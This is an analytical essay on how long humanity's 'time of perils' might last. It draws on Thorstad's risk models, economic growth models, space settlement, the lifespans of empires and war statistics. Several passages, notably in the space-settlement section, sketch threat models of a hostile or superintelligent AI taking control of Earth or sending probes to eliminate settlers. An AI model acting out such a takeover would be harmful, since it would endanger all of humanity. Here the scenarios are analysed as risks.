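With a dangerous period that ends, nearly all the gain can come from the safe future. Let $r$ be 20%, $f$ be 10% and the later risk be 0.01% per century. The safe future is then worth 9,999 centuries. For a two-century period, the second part of the formula is $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 9{,}999$, or about 160 centuries' worth of value. Thorstad gives these gains, in centuries, for other lengths and later risks:

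| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of danger | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The formula reproduces all of these figures. (The paper's text pairs the 160 centuries with a later risk of 0.1%, but the table is right that it belongs with 0.01%.)

Thorstad compares facing a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with facing it for a year. You would have a 64% chance of surviving the weekend, so it would make sense to work hard at improving your odds. You would have practically no chance of surviving the year, so you would do better to enjoy the time you have.

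He challenges the common combination of two views, that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He concludes that these views are compatible only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. As the period approaches 50 centuries, or the later risk approaches even 1%, he finds it very hard to see how reducing risk could be astronomically valuable. He also doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a sharp drop in risk, though he leaves aside the possibility that AI could cause it.

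Even a large cut in risk may not be enough. Thorstad calculates that reducing risk from 20% to 2% in every century, forever, would add only 45 centuries' worth of value. Humanity would then have an even chance of surviving for about 3,400 years.

How short the dangerous period has to be depends on figures nobody knows. If the risk during that period is 20% per century, every ten extra centuries of danger divide the main part of the gain by about ten. Cutting the later risk to a tenth of its level multiplies that part by ten, so the two changes roughly cancel. A later risk of 0.01% per century gives humanity about a million more years on average, which according to Ord is how long a typical mammal species lasts. Carl Shulman has suggested a long-run risk of about one in a million per century. At that level, a dangerous period of 20 centuries would leave a gain of almost 290 centuries, compared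 with about three if the later risk were 0.01%.

The value of later centuries matters in the same way. If a safe century were worth 1,000 times as much as this one, perhaps because far more people lived then, the dangerous period could last about 31 centuries longer for the same gain. It could then last several thousand years, but still not tens of thousands.

The model takes the length of the period as given and calculates what follows. If protecting humanity's future would be far more valuable in a short period, that may be a reason to hope for one, or even to act as if we were in one, but it isn't evidence that the period will be short.

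### Gradual decline and shorter periods

Thorstad's model measures time in whole centuries, and the risk drops all at once. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, presents a version that uses years and also allows the risk to decline gradually. It combines four patterns of risk with five ways the value of the future could grow.

In one example, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for the first five years gains the equivalent of 28.6 years of value. The later risk is about 1% a century, the highest later risk in Thorstad's table, so the example is much less optimistic about the safe future than it may look.

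For a gradual decline, Muñoz Morán sets the risk in year $t$ at

$$r(t) = r_0e^{-\lambda t} + r_\infty$$

where $\lambda$ controls how fast the risk falls and $r_\infty$ is the level it settles at. If that level is above zero, humanity eventually dies out with probability one, however long it takes. If it is zero, the total risk over all time is limited, and humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

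That chance depends heavily on the speed of the decline. The following figures start from the yearly equivalent of one in six per century and let the risk fall towards zero:

| Time for the risk to halve | Time until it is below 1% per century | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 420 years | 77% |
| 260 years | 1,100 years | 50% |
| 500 years | 2,100 years | 27% |
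| 1,000 years | 4,200 years | 7% |

When risk declines gradually, the dangerous period has no natural end date. If the risk halves every 100 years, it falls below 1% per century after about 420 years and below 0.01% after almost 1,100 years. Either threshold could reasonably count as the end of the danger.

Working in years also makes it possible to model a period shorter than a century, which matters if AI speeds up the danger as well as the progress. A shorter period helps humanity only if it contains less total risk. Suppose AI concentrated a 20% risk into ten years, with a risk of 0.01% per century afterwards. Humanity's chance of getting through would be 80%, the same as if the 20% risk had been spread over a century. Cutting that risk by a tenth would be worth about 200 centuries in both cases.

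Danger could also return after a safe period. Muñoz Morán finds that, under the report's default assumptions, adding a second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about 25%. How value grows over time matters far more. With a single time of perils, reducing risk is worth 11 million times as much when each year's value grows with the cube of time as when it stays constant.

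### When a small chance of a short period dominates

A short period of danger followed by lasting safety may deserve a lot of weight even if it seems unlikely. Rethink Priorities points out that just a 10% chance of such a future could make reducing existential risk look far more valuable than other causes, because so many lives depend on it.

Thorstad's figures show how this works. Suppose you give a 10% chance to two centuries of danger followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance to a 20% risk per century that never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries in the hopeful case and 0.1 in the other, so the expected gain is about 16 centuries. The hopeful case supplies over 99% of that gain despite being unlikely, and would still supply most of the expected gain at any probability above about 1 in 1,600.

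This affects what people should do, but it does not change the expected length of the period. Someone who reasons this way still sees a 90% chance that the risk stays high until it kills everyone.

Rethink Priorities also gives a reason to think the hopeful case could be very unlikely. It lists 18 premises behind the argument that AI will end the time of perils and make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. If all were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the argument would have a 0.00038% chance of holding. At 75% each, it would have a 0.56% chance. In the example above, the hopeful case would still dominate at 0.56%, but not at 0.00038%. Rethink Priorities warns that multiplying so many probabilities can mislead, and that some premises may not be necessary. It also notes that acting on tiny probabilities of enormous value strikes many people as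 fanatical.

Most of those premises do not directly affect how long the danger lasts. Several concern how valuable the future would be, including whether animals would suffer in it, and two concern moral theory. Only five concern whether AI that does what people want could bring the risk down and keep it down, for example by dealing with other threats and staying out of the hands of people who would misuse it. If each of those five had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be 3%, and at 75% each it would be 24%. These percentages are still only illustrations, and they assume that the premises are independent, which is unlikely, since AI capable of stopping engineered pandemics would probably also be better at stopping other dangerous AI.

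## What could bring the danger down, and how soon

Whether the dangerous period lasts two centuries or twenty depends on what would end it. The main candidates are better defences, AI that guards against other threats, greater wealth, wiser government and settlements in space. Thorstad doubts most of them for the same reason. People who think the risk is high now usually point to new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will presumably be more powerful still, so their reasoning suggests the risk will keep rising.

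### Shulman's seven reasons

Shulman's forecast that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries rests on seven developments, which the EA Forum entry on the time of perils lists in full. The right-hand column shows Ord's estimate of the danger that each development mainly addresses.

| What Shulman expects | Main danger it addresses | Ord's estimate for this century |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like | 1 in 10,000 |
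| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation are everywhere | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive nuclear winter | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cheap local production makes supply chains short and easy to regrow | Failure to recover from a collapse | No separate figure |
| Space settlements survive disasters elsewhere | Anything confined to one planet | No separate figure |
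| AI that does what people want blocks AI that doesn't, and many other threats | Hostile or uncontrolled AI | 1 in 10 |
| Advanced technology makes policies last, for example by having AI police enforce arms treaties for billions of years | War and new weapons | No separate figure |

Shulman gives a single timescale for the whole list. In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, he puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%.

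Protection from natural disasters is the most believable way to reduce the danger, but it makes little difference. MacAskill puts the risk of a major asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million per year, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. Thorstad points out that full protection would require a way to deflect asteroids, which a mining company or an army could also use to send one towards Earth. Ord has the same worry.

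Defences against disease could matter much more. Filters and lamps that sterilise air don't have to recognise a pathogen, so they would work against one that nobody has seen before. Versions of both already exist, which makes this the item most likely to arrive within decades. But they would have to be in nearly every building and keep working as attackers improved. Thorstad notes that the risk of bioterrorism grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological material. Making and distributing it is getting cheaper too.

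Local production has the same problem. A region that could make its own medicines, chips and machine tools could rebuild after the rest of the world had collapsed, but it could also make its own weapons, and so could a small group within it. Preparing for nuclear winter carries less of this risk, because growing food without much sunlight doesn't help anyone attack. It wouldn't prevent a nuclear war, though, and would mainly ensure that some people survived.

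Even if these defences eliminated the natural, pandemic and nuclear risks, Ord's total for this century would fall only from 17% to about 14%, because most of it comes from AI and unforeseen dangers.

### AI as a guard against everything else

Thorstad leaves AI out of his paper's argument, so he doesn't directly answer the item on Shulman's list that addresses the largest risk. Rethink Priorities suggests several ways that item could fail to reduce the danger. AI might make people richer but no safer, or it might advance bioengineering faster than anyone could learn to manage it.

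Safety could come soon after AGI arrives if the solutions are mostly software, such as tools that find security flaws or check orders for synthetic DNA. It would take longer if they involved rebuilding the ventilation in every city or persuading every nuclear power to accept inspections.

The last item on the list is the best answer to the worry about new inventions. If AI police could enforce a ban on dangerous technologies forever, it wouldn't matter that people kept thinking of new ones. The ban would have to cover almost everybody, since one country outside it could build the forbidden weapon. It would also have to cover the AI police themselves, or whoever gives them orders.

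Shulman expects the world to keep "bouncing around" until it ends up in some stable situation. Unstable arrangements break down, so sooner or later the world should land in one that lasts. This is a decent reason to expect stability eventually, but not by any particular date, and a permanent tyranny would also be stable.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports that Thorstad considers an economic argument the best one for a temporary period of danger. The argument borrows an idea from research on pollution. Poor countries accept dirty air for the sake of growth, but as they get richer they become more willing to pay to clean it up. Pollution therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Existential risk might also rise and then fall as countries get richer.

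Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build this argument in two steps. In the first, the hazard rate $h$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. The total risk, $X$, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and humanity's chance of never suffering a catastrophe is $e^{-X}$. That chance is above zero only if $X$ is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep $X$ finite.

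The same total comes from adding up the risk over levels of technology instead of years:

$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{h(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $A_0$ is today's level and $\dot A$ is how fast technology is advancing when it passes level $A$. If progress were twice as fast throughout, humanity would spend half as long at each level, so both the total risk and the length of the dangerous period would halve. This holds even if faster progress raises the risk at first, because it also brings the safe levels closer.

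Stopping is the worst option in this version, because any constant hazard eventually kills everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If this happened enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

So far, there is no reason to think that more advanced technology will be safer. The second step supplies one by adding a choice. Let $A$ now stand for the most that society could consume with its technology, and let $x$ be the fraction that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. Consumption $C$ and the hazard rate are then

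$$C = Ax, \qquad h = c\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Because $\alpha$ is above zero, better technology always raises the risk if $x$ stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, which means that a society could lower the risk by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

A government chooses $x$ to maximize people's expected wellbeing, while caring less about the future than the present. How much it gives up depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If $\gamma$ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

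At first, the government gives up nothing, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them. The risk rises as technology advances. Eventually it becomes worth paying for safety, and from then on the best policy satisfies

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta h V$$

where $V$ is the value of humanity's future. The left side represents the benefit of consuming slightly more, and the right side the harm from the extra risk. When $\gamma$ is above 1, $V$ levels off, so $h$ has to fall as consumption rises. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, for example, the risk halves each time consumption quadruples.

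The total risk is finite only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls, but too slowly to give humanity any chance of surviving forever. Below 1, the rate settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

### How long the decline would take

The model supports the idea of a temporary dangerous period, but the period it produces is longer than the few centuries that Sagan, Ord and Shulman expect. In the long run, the hazard rate falls each year by

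$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with 2% growth, an $\alpha$ of 1, a $\beta$ of 2 and a risk of about 0.1% per year today. The risk peaks around 2050, at almost 0.2% per year, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on.

After the peak, the decline is slow. With the same values, the equations give a risk of about 5% per century 300 years from now. The risk takes about 690 years to fall below 1% per century and 1,800 years to fall below 0.01%. The following table shows how long it takes to halve, in the long run, under other assumptions:

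| Value of $\gamma$ | 1% growth | 2% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,460 years | 730 years | 150 years |
| 1.5 | 350 years | 170 years | 35 years |
| 2 | 210 years | 100 years | 21 years |
| 3 | 140 years | 69 years | 14 years |

Growth matters so much because society must become enormously rich before the risk falls below 1% per century. By then, the economy could produce about 900,000 times what it can today. Getting there would take 690 years if the economy grew 2% a year, but only about 50 at 30%, the rate Davidson thought AI might bring about.

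If growth stops too early, the risk stops falling too. In Jones's model of a shrinking population, productivity might never even double. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameter values, that would leave the world just past the peak in risk, facing about a one in six chance of catastrophe per century for as long as humanity lasted. If the economy could grow by a factor of $10^{10}$, the risk would settle at about 0.15% per century, which is very low by today's standards but not low enough for humanity to survive forever.

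Expanding into space might not make the total risk finite. The volume of space humanity can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while in this simulation the total risk is finite only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. The total has to be finite for humanity to have a chance of lasting forever, but the danger can become low even if the total is infinite.

The amount people would have to give up is harder to believe. In 300 years, the society in the simulation forgoes almost 97% of what it could consume. This isn't absurd, since its people would still consume more than 13 times as much as people do today. But no government has ever done anything like it for safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates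 the total, since it leaves out what people lose through regulation and what they spend to prevent smaller disasters.

### Thorstad's objections to the economic argument

Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, from 2020, in which consumption caused the risk. That assumption makes sense for climate change, because people burn fuel to produce what they consume. It makes less sense for bioterrorism or AI, where the danger comes from knowledge that people would still have if they consumed less.

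The 2024 version answers part of this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism. But it still assumes that $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, which means that people can offset the danger of any technology by giving up enough consumption. Thorstad doubts this too, because countering some dangers takes new inventions, not just more money or workers, and those inventions can be dangerous themselves. If $\beta$ were no greater than $\alpha$, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

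Nobody has measured either number for existential risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose theirs partly to make the simulation easy to read. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.5 would double the time the risk takes to halve. The model therefore rebuts the claim that risk can't fall while technology becomes more dangerous, but it can't show whether risk is more likely to fall or rise.

Thorstad also doubts that governments will choose the best policy. Safety is a *global public good*, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, so each country would rather leave the cost to others.

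Suppose the world consisted of 20 equal countries that each cared only about their own people. Each would count only a twentieth of the benefit of its sacrifices, so it would wait much longer before making any. With the values from the simulation, the risk would peak at about 1.6% per year around 2160 and take almost 1,300 years to fall below 1% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving would drop from 65% to below 5%.

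### Wisdom, unity and patience

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and expects it to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so much.

Harris notes that some countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people. Even a country with 5% would have only 20 times as many people to protect if unity led it to take account of everybody. Thorstad accepts that this would be worth something, but thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

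That seems too hasty, because a world government would not only care about more people but could also end the arms races that create some of the dangers. In the example with 20 countries, replacing the separate governments with a single one brings safety about 600 years closer, even though the single government cares about only 20 times as many people as each separate one did.

Thorstad doubts that any government will be much more patient than its voters, which seems right, but governments may not need patience to bring the risk down. The government in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation discounts the future by 2% a year, so it gives almost no weight to people living 500 years from now. It still reduces the risk, because it wants to protect people who are alive now or will be soon. The economic argument therefore depends far more on cooperation than on concern for distant generations.

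Cooperation between governments has no obvious timetable. Governments that are frightened enough can sign a treaty in months, but they can also abandon it. Cooperation has to be maintained, whereas a vaccine remains known once it is invented, so a safe century could be followed by a dangerous one.

### When faster growth raises the risk

The argument that slowing growth would be a mistake because it delays safety assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is $A/(1+t)^2$, where $A$ is the level of technology and $t$ is time, so technology makes the world more dangerous while laws and institutions make it safer at a rate that depends only on time. The total risk is finite if technology grows like the square root of time, but infinite if it grows like time to the power of 1.5, in which case humanity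 is certain to die out.

Their conclusion also changes if the danger comes from making new discoveries instead of living with old ones. They call this *transition risk*, and AI may be the best example. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$, the speed of progress raised to some power. If policy stays the same, the effect of going faster depends on $\zeta$:

- If $\zeta$ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.
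- If it equals 1, speed makes no difference, because each discovery carries the same risk whenever it happens.
- If it is above 1, faster progress raises the total risk, because several dangerous experiments at once are worse than the same experiments in sequence.

Good policy can make acceleration safer in the last case, because a government facing more danger at once has more reason to act. This works best when one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, costs the same whether ten laboratories are working or a hundred, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment.

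Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put the result less one-sidedly in the December 2025 revision of the paper. They look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk and find that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite when simultaneous experiments are especially dangerous, but it is never zero if existing technology poses any risk.

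This is consistent with slowing down one dangerous technology. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In this model, going more slowly adds months of exposure to existing systems and leaves the danger of each new advance unchanged. A delay therefore helps only if the company uses the time to learn how to make its systems safer.

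In Gan's scenario, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace, up to a year late, while still using whatever computing power it can spare for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, although the dangerous period lasts longer.

Those figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan calculates that if the whole company worked on safety, the danger would halve about every three months. If the research were much less productive, the company would have to fall more than a year behind to keep the monthly risk under a strict limit.

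A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* has a related worry. If the risk is low now but will be very high when AGI arrives, hurrying brings the danger sooner. In the simplest version of the model, this isn't a problem, because humanity has to go through the dangerous period anyway and should do so quickly. It becomes a serious problem if work done before AGI arrives reduces the later risk, as Gan's safety research does. The commenter also suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which would lower the peak risk without lengthening the dangerous period.

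Competition may prevent both. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms choose between speed and safety as they race to build AGI. When the market is large enough, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can make doom more or less likely, depending on the size of the market.

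### Spreading into space

In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, which MacAskill quotes, Parfit said that putting a few people on other planets and then going further would guard against quite a lot of dangers besides asteroids. Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to travel into space to survive.

Settling space could take a very long time. MacAskill wrote in 2020 that people may well remain mainly on Earth for many thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then stay within the solar system for much longer. If AI speeds up progress tenfold, settlements that would have taken 5,000 years might take 500.

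The best-known current plans are much more ambitious and keep changing. In 2025 Elon Musk hoped to send an uncrewed SpaceX mission to Mars by the end of 2026. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the company had told investors it would go to the Moon first, with an uncrewed landing planned for March 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes Musk as writing that a "self-growing city" on the Moon could take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than 20.

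Even if Musk is right about the dates, a city wouldn't survive for long without supplies from Earth until it could make its own air, food, medicines and spare parts, using technology at least as good as ours. Before then, it might still help if it could outlast a disaster on Earth and send people back afterwards. That would work against a pandemic, provided somebody on the Moon had a working spacecraft and several years of food.

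The more basic problem is that settling another planet protects people best from the smallest risks. An asteroid can't hit two planets, but natural disasters make up less than a thousandth of the total risk Ord estimates. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth. MacAskill likewise thinks that living on two planets would make people only a little harder for a hostile AI to eliminate.

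Settling other planets would help mainly against risks that strike each planet independently. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk that would affect every planet at once, and all other risks add up to about 7% and strike each planet independently. With one planet, the total risk is one in six. With two self-sufficient planets, the chance that the other risks destroy both is about 0.5%, so the total falls to 10.5%. A hundred more planets would barely lower it further. Real settlements would lower the risk less, because wars and engineered diseases can travel between planets.

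Ideas travel even more easily, since a signal takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars. A violent ideology could therefore spread there almost as fast as on Earth. MacAskill lists permanent totalitarianism, a shared moral mistake and doomsday cults among the dangers that settling other planets would do little to prevent. Ord thinks that disease, war, tyranny and bad values are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another, and that a hostile AI would probably affect every planet.

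In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) disagrees about AI. A dangerous program sent by radio needs somebody to receive and run it, and some settlers would leave Earth to avoid this kind of danger. They could refuse all contact, perhaps with help from their own AI. Only a few settlements would have to succeed for humanity to have a long future.

Commenters on the post reply that a hostile AI wouldn't need a receiver. It could send a probe, which is much easier than sending a colony, and a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. People living in sealed habitats would also be easier to kill than people on Earth. Rendall answers that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that defenders would have time to see an attack coming. But an AI that wanted all available matter would have a motive even if the hermits were no threat to it.

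Rendall's argument is stronger for settlements around other stars, where an attack would take years or centuries to arrive. Thorstad accepts that such distances might protect our distant descendants, but objects that settlements that far away are many millennia off, too late for an argument that depends on the danger ending soon. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of surviving for 5,000 years.

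More settlements could even add to the danger. One commenter suggests that some weapons, such as self-replicating machines, might be able to destroy a galaxy. If so, each new civilisation would be another place where someone could build one, and no government could watch over worlds many light years apart. Rendall thinks defenders would usually have the advantage over such distances. That depends on technology that may not exist for thousands of years, so space settlement gives little reason to predict that the danger will end within a few centuries.

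## How quickly states and balances of power change

Treaties and joint safety measures last only as long as governments support them, and no government has been permanent so far. If the pivotal period ends when some political order becomes fixed, it continues for as long as such orders keep breaking up. Historians have dated enough past states to measure roughly how often that happens.

### How long empires last

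*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman 2011) looked at 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates collected by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, and the chance of lasting at least $t$ years was roughly $e^{-t/220}$. A constant hazard rate produces this pattern, so an empire's age does not help predict how much longer it will last.

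Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data on the 41 empires. Of these, 27 lasted at least one century, 18 at least two, 10 at least three and 6 at least four. The share of remaining empires that lasted another century stays between 56% and 67%, and the exponential curve predicts 63%.

If a state today behaves like one of these empires, it has a 4% chance of ending within ten years, a 37% chance of ending within a century and a 1% chance of lasting more than 1,000 years. These chances don't depend on the state's age. Arbesman's curve gives a 250-year-old state a 32% chance of lasting another 250 years, whereas Gott's rule would give it a 50% chance.

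*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test on 168 empires from the past 5,000 years. An exponential curve still fits well, but the mean lifespan is 298 years and the median 210. The mean may be longer than Arbesman's partly because the two datasets count lifespans differently. Ciliberti's data give the Roman and Byzantine empires just over 1,000 years each, while Arbesman's give them 400 and 350.

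Bigger states don't seem to last longer. The database *Cliopatria* covers nearly 700 large states between 3400 BCE and 2024 CE, and most of them, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

### Whether states become fragile with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a state's risk of ending rises steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levels off. Their main sample was 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. A separate database of 291 societies gave a similar result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

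People age much faster than states. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six to seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023) and keeps rising. The risk for states levels off, so a few of them can survive for millennia.

An invented example shows what difference a rising hazard rate makes. Suppose a state's yearly risk of ending climbs evenly from 0.1% at its founding to 0.7% at age 200, then stays there. Its mean life-span is 216 years, almost the same as Arbesman's, but its age now matters:

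| Chance of surviving | Constant risk, mean of 220 years | Rising risk, mean of 216 years |
|---|---|---|
| The first century | 63% | 78% |
| The second, after surviving the first | 63% | 58% |
| Each later century, after surviving the one before | 63% | 50% |

It isn't clear which pattern is right. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the data behind Scheffer's main sample. In it, Kemp objects that Arbesman left out every empire after 600 CE and some earlier ones. But Ciliberti's sample runs much later and still fits a constant rate, and *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also found a constant rate using data that Kemp had gathered. Ciliberti adds that a good fit shows only that the data are consistent with a constant rate.

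The disagreement would matter more for a new world order than for old states, because both sides think the risk is roughly constant after two centuries. If young orders are unusually safe, a new one's first decades would be a poor guide to how long it will last.

How long a state lasts also depends on what counts as its end. Kemp's dataset includes complete collapses, but also coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which hosts the data, warns that many of these events weren't disasters. It also keeps a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. The average of 220 years therefore reflects how long a regime holds power more than how long a society or its laws survive.

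### From single states to the balance of power

A balance of power involves several states, so it should change more often than any one of them ends. If five great powers each lasted 220 years on average and failed independently, the first failure would come after only 44 years on average.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council allow a rough check. At Arbesman's mean, we would expect 1.8 endings in the 81 years since 1945, assuming a new state replaced each one that fell. There have arguably been two, since the Republic of China lost the mainland in 1949 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The close agreement is partly luck, and counting France's new constitution of 1958 as an ending would raise the total to three.

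The leading power seems to change less often. The political scientist George Modelski named Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States as successive world leaders since about 1500, with Britain leading for two cycles of roughly a century each. If replacements happen at random at a constant rate, three in about 450 years is consistent with an average of anywhere from one every 50 years to one every 700. The list is also debatable, since Ming China had far more people than Portugal.

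AI could make such changes much faster. Suppose a country's industry is a tenth the size of its rival's, which grows by 3% a year. If the smaller industry grows by 6% a year, the country needs about 80 years to catch up. If the country had automated factories that doubled about every 2.5 years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, it would need about nine. Political leadership might still take longer to change hands. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, but Britain remained the leading power for decades afterwards.

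None of these rates shows when a single order covering the whole world might form, or how long it would last. Past empires were regional, so when one fell, others carried on and often took its land. In Ciliberti's model, pressure from neighbouring states stops an empire from growing, and the paper lists massive invasions among the likely causes of a large empire's collapse. A world government would have no neighbours, so it would probably be more durable than the empires in these samples, though it could still fall to a coup, a revolt or a natural disaster.

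One long-run trend points towards a single state. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimated the effective number of separate states, a count that gives more weight to large ones. Over 5,000 years, this number fell from about 1,000 to 15 when measured by population, and from nearly a million to 24 when measured by land area. If both declines continued at the same average rate, the number would reach one in about 3,200 years by population and 1,500 years by area.

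Those dates are weak evidence. The number of recognised states has grown almost tenfold in the past 200 years, and a trend measured over 5,000 years can't rule out a sudden conquest or break-up. But if political unification would end the pivotal period, and if it comes no faster than it has historically, the period would last far longer than a few centuries.

### Whether the long peace is a trend

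No war since 1945 has matched the scale of the two world wars. Some scholars think this "long peace" shows that the danger of war is falling. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined at almost every scale, from families to major powers. According to National Geographic's account of his view, even the death tolls of the 20th century may be a smaller share of the world's population than those of earlier wars.

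*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars look like those expected if wars began at random at a constant rate.

The wars vary enormously in size. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, they follow a *power law*, in which about 30% of the wars that reach a given death toll also reach ten times that toll. With a distribution this uneven, long stretches without a huge war are normal even if nothing about the world has changed.

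*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests how unusual the scarcity of large wars after 1939 was. It counts a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated many histories by keeping the year in which each war began and drawing its size at random from the historical record. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long as 1940 to 2003 with five or fewer large wars.

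The test is about large wars between any states. It doesn't isolate wars between great powers, which are too rare for much statistics.

Large wars would have to continue at the post-war rate for another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation for that rate. The data end in 2003, so this would happen between 2103 and 2143. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, it would happen only a few decades sooner. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a war far above the threshold for a large war, but that is consistent with the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years.

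The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar figure with a simpler calculation. Over the past five centuries, there have been about two wars per century big enough to disrupt the whole international system, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, according to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, it would take 150 years without such a war to establish a trend. The chance of going that long without one by luck is about 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the 81 years since 1945, the chance is 19%.

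Braumoeller was more pessimistic about smaller conflicts. He wrote in *Only the Dead* that the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside the jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019). He found no long-run decline in how deadly wars are, though the book recognises Western Europe since 1945 as an "island of peace", according to an ISSF round-table.

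Much of the dispute with Pinker is about what to measure. Dividing deaths by world population almost guarantees a decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset thinks this makes sense only if each extra person adds equally to the violence, wherever they live. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Pinker's measure is still a reasonable way to estimate how likely a given person is to die in a war, but the absolute size of the largest possible war seems more important for humanity's survival.

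Clauset's test could detect only a dramatic change in the risk because there have been so few large wars, and Clauset doesn't claim that it has stayed the same. Clauset told Nautilus a model that also included who was fighting and why might give an answer sooner. Some later analyses that search for a turning point find a decline starting around 1950.

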